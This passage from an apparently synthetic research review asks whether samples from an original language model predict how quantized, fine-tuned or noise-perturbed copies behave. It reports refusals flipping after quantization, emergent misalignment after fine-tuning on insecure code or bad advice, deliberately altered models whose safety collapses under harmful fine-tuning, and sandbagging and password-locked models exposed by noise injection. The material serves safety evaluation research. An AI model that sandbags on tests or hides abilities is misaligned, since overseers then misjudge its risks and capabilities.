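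Flips in high-confidence answers matter more for safety. The 9B model's NVFP4 copy flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the reference was at least 90% confident, and the 27B model's NVFP4 copy flipped 28 of 19,233. No 8-bit copy flipped any such answer.

A hundred samples from the original model would almost certainly have given some warning of each of those 11. The most confident answer that any copy of the 9B model flipped had a probability of 0.969, which leaves 3.1% for all the other options. At that probability, 100 draws would include a different answer about 96% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that would be the answer the copy chose. If the question had 77 options, the copy's choice might have had a much smaller share, but the samples would be just as likely to show that the original's answer wasn't fixed.

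These figures also give a first idea of how far real rounding moves margins. On a yes-or-no question, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of 0.85 logits, and 0.969 to a margin of 3.4. So on this model, 4-bit rounding mostly flipped answers with margins of about a logit or less, and occasionally one with a margin of around 3. A few hundred samples per question would be enough to find the answers that shifts of that size could flip.

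### When confidence stops being a guide

If rounding mainly disturbs answers that the model was unsure about, comparing two precisions should reveal little beyond what the model's own probabilities show. Khan and T tested this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model answered each question, a coarser copy read it too, and they checked how well disagreement between the copies predicted wrong answers. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

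For the 0.6-billion-weight model, the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer had an AUROC of 0.682 on the half of the questions held back for testing. The best disagreement score, from a 6-bit copy, reached 0.684. Adding disagreement to the model's own confidence raised AUROC by about 0.009 on this model and by 0.003 on the 1.7-billion-weight model, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Rerunning the 8-bit copy with the options in a different order worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.732 on the smaller model.

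Khan and T also replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size. For the smaller model at 4 bits, disagreement with the rounded copy scored 0.550 as a predictor of mistakes. Three copies with one kind of matched noise averaged 0.597, and two with another kind averaged 0.511. The noise was about as informative as the rounding, so the experiment gives no evidence that rounding is especially good at finding weak answers. The experiment also didn't test whether the original's samples predict what the rounded copy will do.

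Khan and colleagues' study of option order addresses that question more directly, and its results are much less reassuring. They called a question fragile if reordering the options changed the model's answer, and checked whether the same questions were fragile before and after rounding. The correlation in fragility between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions was at least 0.95 for both Qwen3 models. Between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions, it was 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-weight model and only 0.20 for the smaller one. For the smaller model, the questions that were fragile at 16 bits were therefore a poor guide to which would be fragile at 4 bits.

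Wide margins didn't keep answers stable either. On the questions where the smaller model had its widest margins at 16 bits, reordering the options never changed its answer. After 4-bit rounding, reordering changed the answer in 51% of pairs of orders. For the larger model, the figure rose from 2% to 17%.

These results don't necessarily contradict Blagojevich and Sunderland's, because rounding damaged the copies to very different degrees. The Clef copies lost less than 1 point of accuracy. Khan and colleagues used the simplest kind of rounding on much smaller models, and the 0.6-billion-weight one lost 14 points and chose option A 78% of the time, so its answers depended less on what the options said. The original's confidence seems to be a good guide to a copy's behaviour only when rounding has done little damage. The larger Qwen3 model was between these extremes. It lost 5.6 points of accuracy,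 and which questions were fragile changed a good deal. People do run models with this much damage, so a tester can't assume that the damage is small.

### From multiple choice to refusals

All the studies of flips and confidence used tasks where the model picks one option from a short list. The researchers could read the probability of each option directly, and a single choice determined the label. A refusal, however, can depend on several tokens, and a model that starts to refuse may still comply later.

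The argument about near-ties should also apply to refusals, because it follows from the softmax. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, and rounding moves refusal margins by no more than 3.4 logits, then any refusal that flips had at least a 3% compliance rate in the original model. A hundred samples per prompt would probably have included a compliant answer. Researchers who report flips from refusal to compliance should also report, as a baseline, how many appear when the same copy restarts or answers a second time.

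Rounding may not affect refusals as evenly as it affected the decision tasks, where it pushed some margins up and others down and the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled. If rounding were equally likely to move each prompt's margin towards refusal or towards compliance, it could flip at most about half of the original model's refusals, and the refusal rate could fall by no more than about 50 points. Kadadekar measured falls of 55, 62 and 68 points. If rounding caused those falls, it must have pushed most of the margins towards compliance.

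A shared push of this kind is harder to predict from samples. The original's compliance rates would still show which prompts are likely to flip first, but not whether the push will flip 2% of refusals or most of them. Refusals might move together if they all depend on the same parts of the network, while answers to unrelated trivia questions probably wouldn't.

Kadadekar looked inside the models for such a cause and found only hints. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was true in both safe and dangerous copies. The direction in the network's activations that researchers associate with refusal hardly moved, and its similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every copy. A change in the entropy of the first token didn't distinguish dangerous copies either. The best sign was in the text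 the copies produced. Copies that refused less also opened their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on the wording of refusals flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of 45 copies as low risk. Kadadekar tuned the score on those same copies, so it may do worse on new ones, and computing it still requires running the copy.

A quantized copy could detect a harmful request as well as the original does and still answer it. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this in *Silent Alarm*. They read the words the network has ready just before it starts to answer, and test whether words about danger and refusal are more common for harmful prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming. The method needs one pass per prompt and no judge. It could help explain why a copy fails, but it can't replace counting how many harmful requests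 the copy answers, because a strong internal signal of danger doesn't guarantee a refusal.

The copies discussed so far were made in good faith. People have also deliberately built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so no amount of sampling from the original can guarantee in general that its copies will behave well.

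## Can a small fine-tune make a failure common that the original almost never shows?

Fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot with only a small change to a model's weights, because each training step moves many weights together in the direction that makes the training examples more likely. Rounding errors mostly push the weights in no particular direction.

Let g be the list of how fast a refusal margin changes with each of the model's N weights, and let ε be the total length of a change to the weights. If the change is small enough for the logits to respond in proportion, the best-aimed change of that length shifts the margin by ε|g|. A change in a random direction typically shifts it by only

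ε|g| / √N

For a model with a billion weights, √N is about 32,000. A customer's training examples rarely target refusals directly, but even a weight change whose cosine with g is only 0.01 shifts the margin about 300 times as far as random noise of the same length.

### From none in 50,000 to one in 100

The most direct comparison comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath. They sampled OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and after its last stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as math problems, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

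One request, taken from a collection of real chatbot conversations, asked the model to say something harmful to parents who were planning a big birthday party. Before RLVR, the model refused in all 50,000 rollouts. After 5% of the training, it still never complied in 50,000 rollouts. It complied in about 1 in 300 rollouts after 30% of the training, and in about 1 in 100 by the end.

The earlier checkpoint never complied in 50,000 samples at those settings. By the 3/n rule, its compliance rate was below about 6 in 100,000, so RLVR raised the rate at least 170-fold. A tester who had only those samples would have had no warning of the increase.

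However, Aranguri and McGrath's sampling settings can hide a tendency to comply. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which cuts off unlikely tokens. Suppose a single choice between two tokens decides whether the model refuses. Truncation removes the compliant token once the refusing token leads by 2.06 logits. A model with that margin would comply in 11% of rollouts at temperature 1 without truncation, but would refuse in all 50,000 of Aranguri and McGrath's rollouts. The real case must involve more than one such choice, since a single one would give the finished model a compliance rate of either zero or more than 5%. But truncation can block a compliant answer at any of its tokens, so a small shift at one of them could have allowed the model to comply.

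The 50,000 refusals therefore don't show that compliance was rare in the model's full output distribution. RLVR may have made a nearly absent answer much more likely, or it may have moved a fairly common one above the cut-off. Sampling the earlier checkpoint again at temperature 1 without truncation would show which. The result also covers only one mild request to one small model, and Goodfire doesn't say in its post how typical the request is.

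### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a much larger change in behaviour, called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained security flaws. After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear with secure code, or with insecure code framed as educational.

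The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions its researchers had picked afterwards for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Several groups have reproduced the effect. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four models the same eight questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

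| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and the matching sets of correct answers caused none. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Misaligned answers went from very rare to about 45% of the total.

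The effect isn't universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned with only one of the two seeds, so a tester who knew both the original model and the training data still couldn't have predicted the result. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model learned at least 90% of the coding task first, so the researchers could avoid the misalignment by stopping training early. Paulo and colleagues found misalignment in every model they tried, including ones with 1 to 3 billion weights, but they trained on bad advice instead of bad code, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

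None of these experiments measured how rare bad answers were in the original models. Costa and Vicente sampled 30 answers per question, Paulo and colleagues 10, and Schreiber and Goldstein 3. Even if none of 30 answers to a question is bad, the rate of bad answers to that question could still be as high as about 10%. The averages over all questions show that bad answers were uncommon, but they don't show whether the rate was one in 1,000, which a patient tester would find, or one in a billion.

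### Where the malicious answers come from

Wang and colleagues think the fine-tune strengthens something already in the model. In their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, while learning to predict text. Training on bad advice then strengthens the villains' influence, because villains are more likely to give such advice. The researchers looked for directions in GPT-4o's activations that grew stronger after the fine-tunes. One, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results on four open models, where strengthening a single direction produced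 misalignment rates of up to 62%.

If this account is right, the fine-tune mostly reweights behaviour that the original can already produce, but that behaviour may be too rare to find by sampling. Suppose the original acts as a villain in one rollout in a million, and a villain is twice as likely as the usual assistant to write each training example. If training updated the odds by Bayes' rule, 20 examples would multiply them by 2^20, or about a million, and the villain would appear in about half of all rollouts. A tester would have needed about 3 million draws from the original to be reasonably sure of seeing the villain at least once. Real training can combine evidence from many examples in a similar way, but it doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. If it did, 6,000 examples would leave nothing but the villain, and real models stay mostly aligned.

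Costa and Vicente also asked each model to rate moral statements from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different characters. The KL divergence between the original models' ratings and those of the versions trained on insecure code averaged 2.03 bits (1.4 nats), compared with 0.57 bits for the versions trained on secure code. The four original models, which come from two companies, differed from one another by only 0.19 bits on average. These figures pool all the questions and characters, and they average over the original's answers, which gives a weaker guarantee about coverage than averaging in the other direction. Even so, 1.4 nats is a large gap for a one-digit answer.

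### Failures that are rare in the fine-tune too

A customer's data is more likely to contain a few bad examples than to consist entirely of them. Aranguri and McGrath trained Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice and then asked it, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Even a tester who had the fine-tuned model would need about 30,000 samples to be fairly sure of seeing a harmful answer, unless they made such answers more common, for example by amplifying the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original.

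The good advice seems to be much of what keeps that rate down. When Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on a random 5% of their bad advice and nothing else, about 300 examples, it became slightly more misaligned than with the full set. The choice of examples also mattered, since one selection of 5% led to misalignment rates of up to 60% and another to only 20%. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment became visible in GPT-4o when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The toxic persona direction was already stronger at 5%, while the ordinary evaluation still gave a misalignment score of zero.

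Standard questions can also miss the failure altogether. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat. The model then appeared aligned in the usual evaluation, whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when a system prompt set up a coding task, it gave misaligned answers more often the more insecure code it had trained on. Sampling more answers to the usual questions would probably not have helped much, because those questions lacked the coding context.

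### Harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains no bad examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two public sets of everyday questions and answers. They used 14,624 examples from each set, drawn from versions with the safety-related questions removed. They trained for up to five passes through the data, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests.

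Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. The random seed, which should be a trivial detail, also affected compliance. The largest gap was after four passes through Dolly, when Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Part of that gap comes from sampling at temperature 0.7, since drawing one new answer to each of 440 requests can move a score by about 2 points in either direction. But scores also differed between seeds at temperature 0.

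Fraser and colleagues then had Llama answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. This weakened its refusals far less, so the unfamiliar text must have had more effect than the mechanics of fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, however, complied less after fine-tuning on the two datasets. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures when customers fine-tune a model.

The study didn't test whether the original models sometimes complied with the same requests as the fine-tuned ones. Llama 3.2 1B probably did, since Angell and colleagues found harmful answers to nearly every request when they sampled it repeatedly. If so, sampling would have revealed the failures, but not that fine-tuning on a customer's harmless data would make them routine.

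### Two models with the same refusals

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models that give the same answers could respond differently to the same fine-tune. They trained an altered version of each of three small open models. The altered version refused like the original in ordinary use, but a small, specific change to its activations would make it comply. They then ran two kinds of test on both models in each pair, one that only observes the model and one that disturbs it.

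| Test | Gemma 2 2B: original, altered | Llama 3.2 3B: original, altered | Qwen 2.5 3B: original, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Compliance after a targeted push to the activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Average steps of harmful fine-tuning to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

On direct requests, the altered versions looked at least as safe as the originals. A classifier that read the activations couldn't tell the two apart either. The altered Llama was easier to jailbreak than its original, while the altered Gemma was harder. But all three altered versions lost their safety behavior much sooner under harmful fine-tuning, including on data unrelated to anything used to build them.

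The direction of the push mattered here too. Pushes of the same size in random directions never raised compliance above 12%, even in the altered models. This fits the argument about gradients, although the pushes changed activations rather than weights.

The experiment shows that ordinary refusal rates don't determine how a model's neighbours behave. Drawing thousands of answers per prompt, which Jiang and colleagues didn't do, might still have shown that the altered versions complied slightly more often. They also built the weakness into these models deliberately. When they tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion weights, none of the four that had safety training showed a large weakness of this kind. One of those four, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 16 of 60 requests after a targeted push and with 8 after a random one.

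The last row of the table shows that the unaltered originals also reached 80% compliance within about 25 steps, even though they had refused most or nearly all requests. Someone who sets out to remove a small open model's refusals will therefore succeed whatever its samples look like. Sampling can be informative only about fine-tunes that people make for other reasons.

### Evidence that the original's samples are enough

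Research on reasoning supports the opposite view, with far more measurements than the OLMo result. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. To estimate it, they drew n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

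The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition-style mathematics problems as RLVR went on.

| Version | Solved with 1 try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single try but reduced the number of problems it could solve given many tries. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and in problems that involve images.

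They also listed which problems each version solved, a comparison that safety research lacks. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, the original solved 23 and a version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a list of coding problems, the trained version solved 20, and the original solved 19 of those. Samples from the original therefore included solutions to 38 of the 39 problems the trained version solved.

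Lucky guesses could inflate the mathematics result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest in a grade-school set and for 5 of 6 in AIME'24. Guessing can't explain the coding result, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

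A smaller experiment had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each of them within 64 samples, and it was right 23.5% of the time on a single sample.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RLVR rarely goes further. A common version of the method samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and weights each answer's influence on the training by

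(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r + a small constant)

If every answer in the group is wrong, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yue and colleagues drew 8 answers per problem in their training runs, so a solution that the model found once in 10,000 tries would almost never have earned a reward. A tester with a few hundred samples would have found the solutions that training reinforced.

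Adding solutions from a stronger model can increase the number of problems a model solves, even when it gets many tries. Across five models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 points on average. They then added a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, and repeated this over three rounds with RLVR in between. The share rose by 9.8 points over the original models. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on long solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its original, however many tries both had.

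*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper exception, without a teacher. The researchers invented a puzzle language that no model could have seen before and gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 100 puzzles from one family. The model solved none of them in 128 tries at each. Ordinary RLVR failed, as Cai and colleagues' argument predicts. The researchers then rewarded partly correct programs for about 100 steps before switching to all-or-nothing rewards. For roughly 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end of training it solved the whole family.

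So reinforcement learning can make an answer common even when 12,800 samples from the original model didn't contain it. But this was not a small fine-tune. Each step drew 768 rollouts, so the model had made about 400,000 attempts before the breakthrough, about 30 times the number sampled from the original.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

The number of samples doesn't explain the difference. Yue and colleagues found nearly everything in the original's first few hundred to a thousand samples, while Goodfire found nothing in 50,000. Both used a top-p of 0.95 and almost the same temperature. This truncation makes Goodfire's result less impressive, for the reasons given above, but it strengthens Yue and colleagues' result, because the original covered the trained model's successes even with its unlikely tokens cut off.

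Yue and colleagues counted whole sets of problems, while Goodfire reported a single prompt, so selection may explain some of the difference between their findings. A researcher who looked only for exceptions in Yue and colleagues' data could present the one coding problem that the trained model solved and the original didn't. Nobody knows what share of the prompts that a fine-tuned model newly complies with would be exceptions of this kind.

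The starting rates also differ, and this probably matters more. The original model in the table solved 10% of the mathematics problems on the first try, since nobody had trained it to avoid correct answers. Safety training, however, pushes harmful answers towards zero. It removes the common ones first, so a later fine-tune acts on the rare ones that remain. Schreiber and Goldstein interpret emergent misalignment as the erosion of prior alignment. In their experiments, models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment during training on insecure code.

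This makes the loss of coverage in Yue and colleagues' table relevant to safety. Samples from the original model solved the problems that the trained model solved, but samples from the trained model missed four AIME problems that the original could solve. Developers usually test the last checkpoint, after training has made some answers too rare to show up in samples. A customer's fine-tune that partly undoes the training could make those answers appear again.

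Finally, the reasoning studies measure the behaviour that training rewards, while a safety tester worries about side effects. The argument about groups of wrong answers applies only to rewarded behaviour on the training problems. RLVR can make an insulting answer to the birthday request more likely without ever sampling one, because weight changes that help with other tasks can shift that margin too. Supervised fine-tuning depends even less on the model's own samples, since somebody else wrote the examples. Fraser and colleagues' experiment fits this distinction, because Llama lost little safety when it trained on its own answers.

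A tester can therefore put some trust in the original model's samples when fine-tuning rewards the model's own answers and the tester wants to predict performance on that same task. The reasoning results give much less reason to trust the samples for predicting refusals, or when the model is trained on text it didn't write.

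## What does random noise in the weights reveal that sampling does not?

A few hundred copies of a model, each with different random noise added to its weights, can show how much behaviour varies among slightly different versions, which samples from the original can't. This method needs no training data, but it imitates a customer's fine-tune poorly because noise, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't push the weights in any particular direction.

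### Two ways to make an agent explore

Reinforcement learning researchers compared the two kinds of randomness years before anyone did so with language models. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest may never discover a better one, so training usually adds action noise, such as an occasional random move. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) instead added Gaussian noise to the weights of the agent's network. They drew new noise at the start of each episode and kept it fixed until the end, so within an episode the agent always responded the same way to the same situation.

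One of their tests was a chain of positions with a tiny reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. An agent that flips a coin at each step has about a one-in-a-million chance of moving right 20 times in a row. A single change to the weights that favours "right" everywhere takes the agent to the far end on the first attempt. Adding noise to the actions failed completely on moderately long chains, while adding it to the weights worked. The researchers point out that this problem is extremely simple, because the best strategy is to always go right.

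They also trained agents on 21 Atari games, scaling the two kinds of noise to change the agent's choices by the same amount. Agents with weight noise often did better, especially in games that reward consistent behaviour, such as the racing game Enduro, and did about as well in the rest. In a simulated running task, agents with action noise learned only to flip onto their backs and wriggle forward, while agents with weight noise found better ways to move. Weight noise still failed on Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game. Because weight noise changes behaviour consistently, it can find long sequences of actions that independent noise misses, but only if some nearby set of weights produces them.

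### Weight noise in the training of reasoning models

A language model picks tokens much as an agent picks actions, so raising the temperature is a form of action noise. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests weight noise during RLVR, training in which a program checks the answers. Its method, PSN-RLVR, adds noise to the weights once, keeps it fixed for the whole rollout, and uses the resulting answers to update the noise-free weights. The paper compares this with training at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7, and with raising the temperature only at test time. The table shows the share of problems that versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 256 tries.

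| Benchmark | Average answer length | Weight noise | Best training temperature | Best test temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 23 | 738 tokens | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 923 tokens | 80.1% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| AIME 25 | 1,030 tokens | 62.2% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| AIME 24 | 1,978 tokens | 81.6% | 72.7% | 71.7% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with answer length, because independent noise at every token gradually derails a long argument. This is plausible, but most of the support comes from AIME 24, which has only 30 problems, so the 8.9-point lead over the best training temperature is fewer than three problems. The gap was also smaller on AIME 25 than on OlympiadBench, even though AIME 25 had longer answers.

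Weight noise can also make a model less reliable when it gets only a few tries. For Qwen3-4B, it lowered the share of problems solved on the first try from 33.8% to 31.9% and raised the share solved within 256 tries from 72.0% to 72.5%. A version of the method that adjusted the amount of noise during training avoided this trade-off on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It solved 44.1% of problems within two tries, compared with 42.7% for ordinary RLVR, and 79.5% within 256 tries, compared with 74.7%.

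These figures compare models after training, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage. Noisy copies seem to have found useful solutions that sampling at higher temperatures found less often, but the original model might still have produced those solutions at some low rate. Bai and colleagues examined AIME 24 problems that the original model failed in all 300 rollouts and the trained model solved at least once. With help from Google's Gemini, they judged that the successful answers typically took approaches missing from the original model's rollouts. Training, rather than noise, may explain some of that difference.

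*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) describes a method that learns during training how much noise to add to each weight. In the best version, four noisy copies of the model each wrote four of the 16 answers to a problem. Olmo 3 7B then averaged 44.0% first-try accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.0% after ordinary training, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.9%, compared with 45.4%. With only one noisy copy per training step, Olmo did slightly worse than with none.

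They also counted the problems on which each method produced a correct answer when ordinary training produced none, and the reverse. This count comes closer to measuring coverage than accuracy does. The versions with several noisy copies gained more problems than they lost throughout training. A method that raised the temperature lost more than it gained, and more of its answers were malformed. But the models had already trained differently by then, so the count doesn't isolate the effect of adding noise to a fixed checkpoint.

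How the noise was spread over the weights also mattered. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced the learned noise with equally large noise spread evenly over the weights, their best method performed worse than ordinary training. Evenly spread noise, the simplest kind, may therefore be a poor way to explore how slightly different versions of a model behave.

Rounding errors may help in a similar way. Bai and colleagues report that QeRL, a method by Huang and colleagues that quantizes a model to reduce the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning, also unexpectedly improved exploration. This fits Khan and T's finding that random noise predicted mistakes about as well as rounding errors of the same size.

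### Specialists around large models

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied the neighbours themselves, without training on their answers. They define solution density as the chance that random noise improves a model's score on a task by at least some margin m:

δ(m) = P( s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the model's score, and ε for independent Gaussian noise added to each weight. The experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

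Among 500 neighbours of the smallest model, none matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For the largest model, 64% did. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. These figures are clear evidence that noise damages small models and does little harm to large ones. They are weaker evidence that noise often helps, because if the answers were sampled at temperature 1, as in the paper's main experiments on these neighbours, rerunning the unchanged model would match or beat its earlier score about half the time. The share of neighbours that gained at least 5 points also rose with model size, which is harder to attribute to chance.

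The neighbours of larger models also seemed more specialised. Gan and Isola ranked 500 neighbours on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and computed

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks)

D is 0 if the same neighbours do best at every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose steadily with model size, but chance could also raise it. If noise barely changed a large model, the rankings would depend mostly on luck with the test questions, which is unrelated from one task to another. Choosing neighbours on one set of questions and testing them on another gives better evidence of real specialists. Gan and Isola also did this, and the single best neighbour substantially outscored the original model.

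A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the variety comes from the training data. They trained simple networks to continue curves, then added noise to the weights. The neighbours of a network trained on several kinds of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, produced continuations of those various kinds, while nearly every neighbour of a network trained only on straight lines continued a straight line. If language models behave the same way, their neighbours mostly produce the kinds of text found in the training data, which would include a good deal of harmful text.

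### Votes over samples and votes over neighbours

Comparing a vote among many neighbouring models with a vote among many answers from one model can show whether the neighbours add anything that samples don't. Gan and Isola made 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training questions, and took their most common answer. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of a single answer and of a vote over repeated samples from the original model.

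| Model and task | Single answer | Vote over samples | Vote over chosen neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 12.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 82.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 72.2% | 86.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 81.4% | 89.5% |

The neighbours scored higher in every comparison, and by a huge margin on Countdown. But Gan and Isola used correct answers to choose the neighbours and not for the vote over samples. They also ran a fairer test, in which they first trained a single model on the training questions and then took a vote over its samples. With Qwen2.5-3B, this method scored 61.9% on Countdown and 87.9% on GSM8K, slightly better than the chosen neighbours. With OLMo 3 7B on Countdown, the neighbours still scored higher, at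 85.0% to 75.6%. Much of the neighbours' advantage in the table therefore seems to come from the selection.

A vote also doesn't show whether the original model ever gives the neighbours' answers, which is what a safety tester most wants to know. The paper has figures labelled as the share of problems solved at least once in 50 samples, but they can't be used to measure this because they are inconsistent with the voting results. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, the figure is 19.5%, while the vote over samples scored 30.8%. An answer can't win a vote without appearing at least once, so the two figures can't describe the same samples.

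Many of the gains were only in formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K under a strict checker that rejects correct answers in the wrong format. The chosen neighbours scored 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems that the original had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. The neighbours lost only 0.7 points on problems that the original had answered correctly. So about three fifths of the improvement came from answers that were already visible in the original's output. With a second try, the original might also have solved some of the problems it got wrong.

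Gan and Isola measured performance on tasks and didn't test harmful behaviour. They suggest that a model's neighbours may include various "personalities", but they didn't look for a neighbour that refuses less. To look for one directly, researchers could test 5,000 neighbours on harmful requests and select the one that refuses least.

### Noise as a test for hidden ability

A model may do badly on a test because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers could cause this on purpose, to make a model look less dangerous than it is, or it could arise in training. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that adding noise to the weights should almost never make a model much better unless the model is sandbagging. If it is, the noise may disrupt whatever suppresses the ability before it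 ruins the ability itself.

The researchers tested 100 noise levels, up to a standard deviation of 0.01, with five random seeds each. Some models were made to sandbag, either by a prompt telling them to answer wrongly or by fine-tuning that "password-locked" them, so that they did well only if the prompt contained a password. The best score divided by the score without noise ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 in ordinary conditions and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it hadn't trained on.

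In some of these cases, ordinary sampling would also have raised suspicion. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the model scored below about 10% without noise. It was answering science questions with mostly four options, on which guessing would score about 25%. To score that far below chance, a model has to know many of the right answers and avoid them.

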